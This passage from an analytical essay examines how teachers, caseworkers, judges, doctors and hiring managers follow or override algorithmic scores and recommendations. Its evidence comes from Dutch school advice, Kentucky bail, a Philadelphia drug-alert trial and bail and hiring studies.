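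| Level | What the technology does | What the teacher does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Organises nothing | Controls everything | Most classrooms until about 2006 |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Supplies materials and information | Controls and monitors everything | A dashboard of pupils' progress |
| 2. Partial automation | Controls a few specific tasks | Controls the rest and monitors the software throughout | Snappet, which selects problems for each pupil |
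| 3. Conditional automation | Controls more tasks and alerts the teacher when she is needed | Monitors, and takes over when necessary | Cognitive Tutor, which selects problems and comments on each step |
| 4. High automation | Controls learning within one subject | Steps in only in exceptional cases | MathSpring, which guides pupils through maths |
| 5. Full automation | Controls learning in all subjects | Has no role | None yet |

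De Mooij and colleagues place teachers who monitor the tool continuously at level 1 and those who check it only occasionally at level 2. The same software can therefore be at different levels depending on who uses it, so a school can't tell from the product description how much its teachers decide.

The second placement is questionable, however. In Molenaar's account, a teacher at level 2 still monitors the software completely. She can safely pay less attention only at higher levels, where the technology detects when it has reached its limits and alerts her. The trial paper describes no such warning in the lesson planner. If the planner has none, a teacher who checks it only occasionally is supervising it less than level 2 requires, without the warnings that would make this safe at level 3.

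Logs of teachers changing the difficulty or path that an adaptive system has set for a pupil would be better evidence. Holstein and colleagues reported that teachers regularly make such changes, but published counts seem to be lacking. In the closest recent study, *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice*, Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate (2025) watched six Flemish teachers use software that recommended exercises and whole lessons for their classes.

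The teachers looked at the recommended lessons but mostly built their own, sometimes using a recommended exercise. They often found that a recommendation had the right topic but the wrong level, and they repeatedly opened an item, looked through it and left. One teacher received different versions of her own material. On average, the teachers rated the quality of the recommendations 2.9 out of 5.

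These Flemish teachers departed from the software freely, but it was also easy to ignore. It offered up to 50 items, and nothing happened if they chose none. When an adaptive system has already started a pupil on a path, the teacher has to reverse that choice to depart from it, and we cannot infer from the Flemish records how often teachers would do so.

### Caseworkers and the risk score

Logs record what people did but rarely what they were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of what people said while they decided. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to discuss reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. The researchers analysed 207 reports from 41 recorded meetings. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could see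 a risk score.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. At the time, a score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant 35 per cent. The software used records of earlier contact with child welfare and public benefits, not the new report. Caseworkers looked at the score only after they had reviewed the family's history and the report, discussed them and reached a view.

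When the score supported a team's view, the team moved on, and nobody in the researchers' transcripts questioned such a score. Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle. One called 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed what share of children with each score had later been removed, but the teams discussed only the score.

Their complaint was reasonable, because they had to choose between investigating and doing nothing, and no rule specified which choice a score of 12 supported. Such a score is not a recommendation, so nobody can override it. Scores near either end of the scale worked more like recommendations, because everyone could see which choice they supported.

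When an extreme score contradicted the team's view, the caseworkers usually discounted it. They said the software gave too much weight to old events or to things like alcohol, or lacked information about the family's present situation. In one case with a score of 19, they decided not to investigate because the recorded problems "are from the past" and the agency had already looked into them.

Some of these explanations were sound, since the software did ignore the new report. Others were guesses, as when caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although the software did not use criminal records. Some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials. They also looked for faults only when they disagreed with the score, which suggests they were partly defending a decision they had already made. Because the study did not follow the children, it can't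 show whether the caseworkers or the scores were right.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to take no action, saw a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other) and decided that someone should look into the allegations. Both changes were towards caution, as one would expect if caseworkers fear missing a child in danger more than investigating a family needlessly.

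The researchers also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, and took this as further evidence that the scores had little influence. The test is weaker than it sounds because there were so few reports. The estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score increasing the odds of an investigation by almost 80 per cent, or reducing them by more than 60 per cent.

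The lack of a link is also odd, because if the caseworkers and the software had been assessing the same danger, they should have agreed fairly often even if nobody had looked at the score. They were probably assessing different things. The software used a family's past to predict removal over two years, while the caseworkers decided whether this report justified a visit. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of the caseworkers keeping their discretion than the statistics are.

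Several features of the process helped the caseworkers keep their discretion. They formed a view before they saw the score, they decided as a group, and they had learned in training that the score did not require any particular action. They also had about 12 minutes for each report, three times as long as the recruiter allowed herself for an application she read properly. They still felt some pressure, and in one meeting they worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision not to investigate "because of the score". The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them. The tool was new, and teams might treat it differently after several years.

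### Why the override rate does not measure discretion

Doctors in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review overrode about four in five interaction alerts, and the teachers on Tutoria changed about one draft in five. Override rates record how often people depart from a system, so these figures don't show that the doctors had four times as much discretion. Discretion depends on what a person could do if she disagreed. How often she departs from the system also depends on how often it is wrong, whether she notices, and whether the matter is worth the effort.

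Clinicians can depart from a system often overall and still have little discretion in the cases that matter most. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they applied to, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders stopped 1 per cent.

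| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Prescriptions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 3.1% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 45.8% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 99.0% |
| All | 123,914 | 40,877 | 67.0% |

Doctors went ahead with two-thirds of the flagged prescriptions overall, but this is weak evidence that they decided freely, because much of that figure comes from reminders they could easily ignore. They almost never got past a mandatory alert. Part of the difference must come from the alerts' content, because mandatory alerts are meant for the most dangerous prescriptions, which doctors would often have withdrawn anyway. A randomised trial of a hard stop, a screen that blocks an order unless the doctor changes it or obtains an exception, gives better evidence of the effect of the block itself.

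A low rate of departure is just as ambiguous. Suppose three teachers each send 100 AI drafts of feedback without changing any. The first reads them all and agrees with them. The second reads none. The third dislikes 30 of them, but her head of department has asked staff to stop rewriting the software's feedback. The log is the same for all three. The first two have full discretion, though only the first used it, and the third has lost some of hers.

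The same problem would arise if the Home Office published how often its officers reject IPIC's suggestions. A rejection rate of 2 per cent would be equally consistent with the department's claim that staff are free to disagree with a tool that is usually right and with Privacy International's suspicion that they approve whatever they see. To tell the two apart, someone would have to sample the suggestions, establish independently which were wrong, and calculate what share of those the officers had rejected (the catch rate). If officers had accepted many of the wrong suggestions, the next step would be to ask them whether they had missed the mistakes or had noticed them and accepted the suggestions anyway.

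## What happens when the rule on departing changes

We can learn more about discretion from an override rate when the rule on overriding changes while the work stays much the same. This has happened in Dutch primary schools, in Kentucky's bail courts and, as an experiment, in two Philadelphia hospitals.

### Dutch schools: raise the advice or explain

At about age 12, Dutch pupils receive advice on which secondary school track to take. The tracks run from practical training through vmbo (preparation for vocational courses) and havo (preparation for higher professional education) to vwo, which leads to university. The teacher first gives provisional advice. The pupil then takes a language and arithmetic test, and the result also indicates a track. If that track is higher than the one the teacher advised, the result amounts to a recommendation to raise the advice, and a school that keeps the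 teacher's advice overrides that recommendation.

Through the 2022–23 school year, a school in this position only had to reconsider its advice. Since 2023–24 it has had to raise the advice unless that would not be in the pupil's interest, and a school that declines must give its reason. It may also raise the advice only partway, for example from vmbo/havo to havo when the test pointed to havo/vwo. Kolbe and van Onna (2024) explain in *Doorstroom na een bijgesteld schooladvies* that the school must put the reason in its pupil records, and that one small group of pupils with advice for practical training is exempt from the rule.

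*Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026), the newest official monitor, counts 57,559 pupils who scored above their provisional advice in the last year of the old rule. Schools raised the advice of 29.2 per cent of them, compared with 76.5 per cent of such pupils in the first year of the new rule and 71.1 per cent in the second, 2024–25. The override rate, the share whose advice schools did not raise, therefore fell from 71 to 24 per cent and then rose to 29. *Vragen van het lid Rooderkerk (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Rooderkerk and Becking, 2025), an exchange between an MP and the responsible minister, says schools raised the advice of "three in four" under the new rule, which fits the first year better than the second.

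A new test also replaced the old one in 2023, and schools now hold it earlier in the year, so that pupils know their final advice when they apply to secondary schools. Under the old calendar, a revision could come too late to help much. In Kolbe and van Onna's sample of earlier pupils, schools raised the advice of 11 per cent, but only 7 per cent started secondary school at the higher level. The new calendar may therefore have made teachers more willing to revise, regardless of the change in the rule.

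The new test probably doesn't explain most of the jump in revisions. The revision rate had risen from 23 to 29 per cent over six years, and then it rose by 47 points in one year, in every group that the monitor reports. For years, when pupils' test results were higher than their schools' advice, teachers had left the advice unchanged in seven cases out of ten. Unless the new test is far more convincing than the old one, most of the extra revisions went to pupils whose schools would previously have kept the lower advice. Schools kept the right to decide, but they lost much of their real authority over these pupils' advice to the test.

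### What the schools kept

Schools still seem to weigh the evidence, as they are less likely to raise their advice when the test result is only slightly higher. Except for vwo, test results name pairs of tracks, such as havo/vwo. A pupil advised plain havo counts as scoring higher with a result of havo/vwo, which is only half a step up. A pupil advised vmbo/havo has to score a whole category higher. In 2024–25 schools raised the advice of 68 per cent of eligible pupils in the first group and 89 per cent in the second.

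Some schools may treat the rule as automatic. Before the change, about 9 per cent of schools raised the advice of all or a large majority of their eligible pupils. Afterwards, that share rose to 58 per cent and then fell to 50. In the two years after the change, 240 schools raised nobody's advice, but most of them had few eligible pupils or none. Vreeken and colleagues found that only 29 schools, about 0.5 per cent of the total, had at least five chances to raise a pupil's advice and took none. The education ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) that it was discussing with the school inspectorate whether to study the reasons.

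Vreeken and colleagues interpret the fall in the revision rate in the second year as a sign that revising had become less automatic, but their counts allow another reading. Schools declined to raise the advice of 12,232 pupils in the first year and 12,953 in the second, almost the same number. The rate fell mainly because the number of eligible pupils dropped from 52,161 to 44,768. Kolbe and van Onna had warned that teachers might anticipate the rule when they gave their provisional advice. If teachers now advise a higher track wherever they expect the test to force one, the remaining cases will be those in which they disagree with the test most. But the share of eligible pupils had begun to fall before the new rule, so the figures don't prove that teachers are doing this.

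The teacher commits to an opinion before seeing the recommendation, so the records include an initial judgment, which drug-alert logs lack. This order also keeps the result from influencing the provisional advice, much as the caseworkers in Colorado discussed a family before looking at its risk score. But the Dutch teacher's first opinion counts for less once the result is known, because the law specifies what the school should do if the two disagree.

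Under the law, a test result can raise a school's advice but never lower it. Suppose that teachers judged 100 pupils perfectly, but the test by chance underrated 15 of them and overrated another 15. If schools followed the rule every time, the 15 overrated pupils would move up by mistake and nobody would move down. The government accepts this because it considers underestimating pupils the greater problem. A rising revision rate is therefore not in itself a sign of more accurate advice.

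### Which pupils gained

The table shows the share of eligible pupils whose advice schools raised. The monitor classifies pupils by a disadvantage score rather than by income. Statistics Netherlands calculates the score from factors such as the parents' education, country of origin and problem debts. The 15 per cent of pupils with the highest risk of underachieving form one group, and those with the lowest risk form another of about the same size.

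| Pupils | 2022–23, old rule | 2023–24, new rule | 2024–25, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 76.5% | 71.1% |
| Girls | 29.3% | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| Boys | 29.1% | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| Dutch origin | 25.2% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| Other European origin | 34.6% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Origin outside Europe | 41.2% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Most disadvantaged | 33.8% | 80.3% | 74.8% |
| Middle group | 27.7% | 74.6% | 69.0% |
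| Least disadvantaged | 32.0% | 84.7% | 80.4% |
| Schools in the most urban areas | 41.6% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Schools in the least urban areas | 23.1% | 67.8% | 62.8% |

The most disadvantaged pupils were slightly more likely than the least disadvantaged to get a revision under the old rule, but are almost six percentage points less likely to get one under the new rule. The tracks they start from do not fully explain the difference. Among eligible pupils with provisional advice for havo, schools raised the advice for 72 per cent of the most disadvantaged and 78 per cent of the least. At the most practical level of vmbo, schools raised it more often for the most disadvantaged. Rooderkerk, the MP, suggested that pressure from parents strongly influences who gets higher advice. That would fit the figures for havo, but the monitor has no data on parents' behaviour.

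Disadvantaged pupils still had their advice raised most often, because teachers more often underestimate them relative to their test results. In 2024–25, 38 per cent of the most disadvantaged pupils scored above their provisional advice, compared with 14 per cent of the least disadvantaged. As a result, 28 per cent of all pupils in the most disadvantaged group received higher advice, about twice the share under the old rule.

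The effect on girls is in dispute. Rooderkerk told the minister, Becking, that the test does not correct the low advice girls receive. He answered that it corrects much of the problem, since about 21,000 girls had their advice raised in the first year of the rule, up from about 8,500. Both have a point, because many underestimated girls now get higher advice, but so do many underestimated boys, at nearly the same rate. In 2024–25 girls were 3.7 percentage points less likely than boys to receive provisional advice for havo or above, and 3.4 points less likely to receive final advice at that level. The rule hardly narrowed the gap at that boundary, though this measure misses revisions within vmbo, where most revisions happen.

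No one yet knows whether the extra revisions put pupils on the right track, because the first pupils under the new rule have only just reached their third year of secondary school. Kolbe and van Onna, of the research arm of the test maker Cito, followed 80,510 pupils who had taken the old test. Of those who started at their raised level, almost one in five had dropped to a lower track after two years. Among pupils who scored higher but started at the original level, about one in 33 dropped, while between 35 and 50 per cent moved up.

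Those figures suggest that schools had held many pupils back. But under the old rule, schools chose whose advice to raise, and presumably picked the pupils they thought most likely to cope. The new rule adds pupils they had doubts about. If those doubts were justified, more than one in five of the added pupils may drop, and the earlier pupils' results would be a poor guide to theirs.

### Kentucky: the same prediction, with a recommendation added

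The Dutch reform changed what schools had to do about a recommendation they already received. In Kentucky, judges already had a prediction, and the legislature added a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright (2025) used this change to measure the effect of a recommendation by itself.

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court official telephoned a judge, described the case and the defendant, and got a decision on bail within minutes. The official had a risk score of 0 to 24 points, based on a checklist of items such as missed court dates and pending cases. Judges heard only whether the risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). Albright uses the term "lenient bail" for release without payment.

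From 8 June 2011, a new law made lenient bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk and set no recommendation for the rest. The checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the official, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The boundary at 14 points was a political choice. About 90 per cent of defendants scored below it, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent of cases. If legislators had wanted the recommendation to match existing practice, they would have drawn the line below 4. The same scores could have supported a much harsher recommendation, so the people who drew the line exercised discretion that judges would otherwise have had.

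Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out minor offences for which the same law directed police to stop making arrests. She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the cases with a recommendation relative to those without one, an increase of about half from a base of 31 per cent. Judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases with a recommendation against it.

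The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the law also required the risk level to be mentioned on the telephone. Some judges may have decided without it before, in which case the reform gave them a prediction as well as a recommendation. To separate the two, Albright compared defendants who had almost the same score but fell on either side of a boundary between risk levels.

| Boundary | What changes there | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after |
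|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 points | The label, from moderate to high, and after the law the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 to 6 points | The label only, from low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap at the upper boundary grew by 6.2 points, which would be the effect of the recommendation if all judges had already been using the labels. The lower boundary can be used to estimate how often they were. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that boundary, so the gap there should have been equal in both periods if every judge had already been using the labels. The earlier gap was 80 per cent of the later one (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges had been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases.

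The remaining 20 per cent could account for part of the 6.2 points. If L is the effect of the moderate label, compared with the high one, then the effect of the recommendation is

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L.

The label's effect can't have been larger than 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of it can't have exceeded the earlier gap of 6.5 points. R, the recommendation's effect, therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the boundary received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient bail in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. In absolute terms, about one marginal defendant in 20 was released without payment because of the recommendation.

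The evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which lasted less than three months. The earlier gaps are based on far fewer cases than the later ones, and the change at the lower boundary was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate of 80 per cent, and the limits that depend on it, are therefore less certain than they appear from the arithmetic.

### Is it blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but if she sets bail that a defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether he would have behaved well. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to be harsh. After June 2011, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could say that the legislature had recommended it. In the threshold model, this increases s, the share of blame a person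 escapes by following the system.

She contrasts this with the idea that a recommendation only conveys information. The new law had a large effect, which appeared at every score from 0 to 13. If recommendations only conveyed information, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear that a defendant was at moderate risk. The lenient bail rate rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent even among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without software.

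This is good evidence against the simplest version of the information theory, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Judges heard labels without probabilities, so they may have learned from the law that the state considered a moderate risk acceptable. Some may have followed it because they thought judges should respect the legislature. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason. Albright did not observe blame or ask judges about it, and she calls her results "consistent with" the blame explanation.

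Albright's supporting examples come from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That finding fits fear of blame better than respect for the legislature. A more direct test would be whether Kentucky's recommendation had a larger effect on judges about to face an election.

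Two other studies she cites support the broader claim that recommendations influence decisions. When American immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their software, releases fell by half, though the predictions changed at the same time. In an older study of sentencing guidelines, Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at cases in which someone had added up the recommended sentence wrongly, and found that judges' sentences moved towards the mistaken figure. An arithmetic error contains no information about the defendant, so the judges must have responded to the recommendation itself.

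### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals to see whether software could prevent doctors from ordering the two drugs together. They published the results in 2010.

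Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to what they called a nearly hard stop or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, the stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

| | Near hard stop | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
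| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with an important delay in treatment | 4 | None reported |

The stop quadrupled the share of clinicians who backed down. A summary by an American health agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), describes it as a warning that "essentially prevented" doctors from prescribing the two drugs together. That is too strong, since doctors reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts. The inconvenience changed most decisions, but doctors who were determined to prescribe the drug still could.

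After six months the university's ethics board ended the trial. Two patients who needed the antibiotic immediately had waited for it, as had two who needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

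If clinicians facing the stop had changed their orders at the same low rate as those not facing it, they would have done so after about 26 alerts. The stop therefore changed about 85 further orders, while four patients were treated late, or one for every 21 of those changes. Whether the delays were justified depends on how many serious bleeds the 85 changes prevented, but the trial's main measure was what doctors ordered.

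Another problem with that measure is that it counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder within ten minutes, whatever the patient needed. A doctor who gave up on an essential antibiotic would have improved the result. Some patients do need both drugs, including some with HIV, and Penn Medicine reported that about 300 a year still received them under the pharmacist system that the hospitals kept. A high compliance rate can therefore include the mistakes that overriding is meant to prevent.

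### Later work on hard stops

The trial is now two decades old, and hospital software has changed since. Later reviewers have mostly favoured alerts, while still acknowledging the trial. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing and that most of those that followed patients reported benefits. It described the Philadelphia delays as an exception. It also noted that wound infections rose at one hospital after an alert encouraged doctors to stop antibiotics sooner following heart surgery.

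A separate review of hard stops concluded that they have an important role but need careful checks for harm and testing with the people who will use them, according to TechTarget. Clinicians accepted the stops well in two of the studies. In one of these, the likely reason was that clinicians rarely encountered a stop, which fits the idea of alert fatigue.

A trial at the University of California, San Francisco, provides a contrast. The hospital wanted doctors to prescribe more anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can reduce the need for opioids. Its software used what Bongiovanni (2023) also calls a hard stop, which kept doctors from finishing a set of pain orders until they had actively chosen whether to include one of these painkillers. Bongiovanni (2023) found no statistically significant difference in how often patients received them or in patients' pain scores.

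At the San Francisco stop, doctors could answer yes or no with the same effort, while the Philadelphia stop made one answer less convenient. The drugs and the patients also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that an interruption changes decisions mainly when it makes one answer harder to give than the other. Researchers in San Francisco later tested a version in which the software had already ticked the painkiller and doctors had to untick it to leave it out.

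### How far each design can identify the cause

The Philadelphia trial provides the strongest evidence about cause. It assigned clinicians to the stop at random, so differences in skill or caution between the two groups are unlikely to explain the 44-point gap. But the stop differed from the usual procedure in several ways. It blocked the order, required a certificate and replaced a pharmacist with a screen. The trial measured only the combined effect of these changes, so it can't show how much each contributed.

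Kentucky didn't assign recommendations at random, so Albright has to assume that low- and high-risk cases would have followed the same trend without the new law. The two groups did follow the same trend in the few months she could check, and the sharp cutoff at 14 points gives her a second comparison that doesn't depend on groups with very different scores being alike. Her design provides good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but much weaker evidence about why.

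The Dutch figures cover the whole country, so they have no comparison group. The jump was so large and sudden that it is hard to believe the reform had no effect. But the government changed the duty, the paperwork, the test and the calendar together, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed. They do cover more than 160,000 pupils a year, and they show what happened in the second year, which a six-month trial could not.

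| | Dutch schools | Kentucky bail | Philadelphia hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rule | From a duty to reconsider to a duty to raise or explain | A recommendation added to an existing prediction | A block with an inconvenient exception |
| Comparison | Earlier years | High-risk cases, and cases near the boundary | Clinicians assigned by chance |
| Effect on agreement | From 29 to 76 per cent in a year | 15 points overall; 5 to 6 at the boundary | 57 per cent against 14 |
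| Other changes at the same time | New test and earlier calendar | Compulsory mention of the risk level | No pharmacist's intervention |

These effects are not on a common scale, so they don't show that requiring a written reason has a stronger effect than blocking a screen. The Dutch law requires a reason, but it also changed the default. When a school did nothing special, the advice used to stand, and now it goes up. A head teacher who raises an advice may be avoiding the paperwork, or she may simply be following the new legal default.

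An education ministry could separate these motives at little cost. It could keep the duty to raise the advice and randomly choose some schools that must record a reason for every decision on an eligible pupil, whether or not they raise the advice. The others would explain only their refusals, as now. If the first group refused more often, having to explain only refusals would be discouraging schools from refusing. If both groups refused equally often, the pressure would come from the duty itself, and a shorter form would not give teachers more discretion.

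## Whether overrides improve decisions

Changing a rule can make people follow a system more often, as Albright found in Kentucky, but we can't tell from that whether their decisions get better. If there are two options and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides improve decisions overall only when the recommendation was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Researchers often can't count those cases because nobody knows how each one would have turned out.

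### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the selective outcome problem, the decision that researchers want to assess also determines which outcomes they can see. A judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have come back for trial. An employer knows how long the people it hired stayed, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. A child protection agency learns most about the families it investigates.

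Researchers can see when a judge mistakenly releases someone but not when she mistakenly detains someone, so a simple tally of her overrides would cover only the lenient ones. They also cannot assume that the people she detained would have behaved like released people with the same score, because she presumably had a reason for treating them differently.

Software has the same difficulty, since it learns from people who were previously accepted. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman tested screening algorithms on recruitment data from a Fortune 500 company. An ordinary algorithm chose interviewees who were more likely to be hired, but it chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Another version, which sometimes selected unfamiliar kinds of applicant to learn about them, improved both the hiring rate and the diversity of the interviewees. The result of comparing people with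 an algorithm therefore depends partly on how good the algorithm is.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) worked around the missing outcomes for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm scored defendants using factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release for about 84 per cent of them. Judges were free to disagree. Angelova and colleagues report that they detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained, for an overall override rate of 18 per cent. By law, only the risk of misconduct mattered, meaning that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before his case ended, so there is a clear standard for calling an override right or wrong.

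Judges also differ in strictness. A strict judge releases fewer people and may see less misconduct among them, even if she is poor at telling who is risky. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compare her results with what would have happened if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who departs from the recommendations only because she is stricter would release exactly those people, so the comparison would show no difference.

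Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants.

| Defendants | Number | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 80 lowest scores, released | 70 | 8 |
| Among the 80 lowest scores, detained | 10 | Unknown |
| Among the 20 highest scores, released | 10 | 4 |
| Among the 20 highest scores, detained | 10 | Unknown |

Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants and 12 of them, or 15 per cent, get into trouble. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, including ten she detained. Eight of the 70 she also released get into trouble, but nobody knows how the other ten would have behaved. The algorithm's rate would be 10 per cent, better than hers, if all ten had behaved well, and 22.5 per cent, worse than hers, if none had. In the real data, between none and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the defendants they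 detained.

The question can be settled because defendants could not choose their judge. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges almost by chance. Suppose a more lenient colleague heard 100 similar cases and released all 80 of the lowest scorers, and ten of them got into trouble. That rate of 12.5 per cent is a fair estimate of the algorithm's rate for the first judge's cases too. Her 15 per cent is therefore 2.5 percentage points worse. By this estimate, two of the ten low scorers she detained would have got into trouble, while four of the ten high scorers she released in their place did.

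There is not always a judge who releases everyone, so for each score cutoff the researchers plot every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The result depends on the line staying straight at high release rates, where there are few judges, but extending it in other ways changed the main finding little.

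### How the judges did

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 per cent. They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10 per cent did better. The standard error is about six points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to a little over 20 per cent.

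The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. This is possible because the defendants the judges jailed were apparently less risky, overall, than those they released. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released were involved in misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent. Per 100 defendants, releasing the 17 in jail would therefore have raised the number of misconduct cases from about 13.2 to 14.7, a rate of about 9 per cent among those 17.

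This comparison with chance is much less reliable than the comparison with the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41 to 92 per cent, depending on the method of estimation. Money bail may also explain much of the poor performance. Judges required it in almost half of all cases, though the algorithm never recommended it, and release then depended on whether the defendant could pay. Many judges may have been worse at predicting who could pay than who was risky. When the researchers counted only releases without money bail, 8 per cent of the judges did worse than chance, though nearly all still did worse than the algorithm.

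### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode about as often as the others. They were no more experienced and did not differ noticeably in sex, race, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Both groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained software to imitate each group's decisions from the information the algorithm had, and the two imitations performed almost identically. But the better judges outperformed their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked.

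Some of that information was in the reports on each defendant. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on file, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. The better judges also treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so the weaker judges had not sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness.

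The weaker judges also became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra caution mostly affected low-risk defendants and did not noticeably reduce misconduct, so the weaker judges were probably reacting to the shock of the arrest rather than learning from it.

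Some of the better judges' success may have come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were about 13 percentage points more likely than other judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol. If supervision and treatment work, their defendants would have behaved better even if all the judges had released the same people. This is one reason to treat the evidence on causes as only suggestive, as the researchers do. The researchers also counted a judge as better unless there was at least a 90 per cent chance that she did worse than the algorithm, so the better group includes some doubtful cases.

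### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. The researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over a higher-rated one.

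The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. When a manager's rate of overriding the hiring test was one standard deviation higher, her hires stayed about 6 per cent less time, after allowing for the location and the mix of applicants. Introducing the test lengthened stays by roughly a quarter at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

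These figures compare managers, not individual overrides, and no one randomly assigned managers different amounts of discretion. A manager might override more because her green applicants were unusually weak. Because the data did not include job offers, she might also seem to override when green applicants had actually turned her down. Hoffman and colleagues' best answer uses applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month, which provides a few outcomes that would normally be missing.

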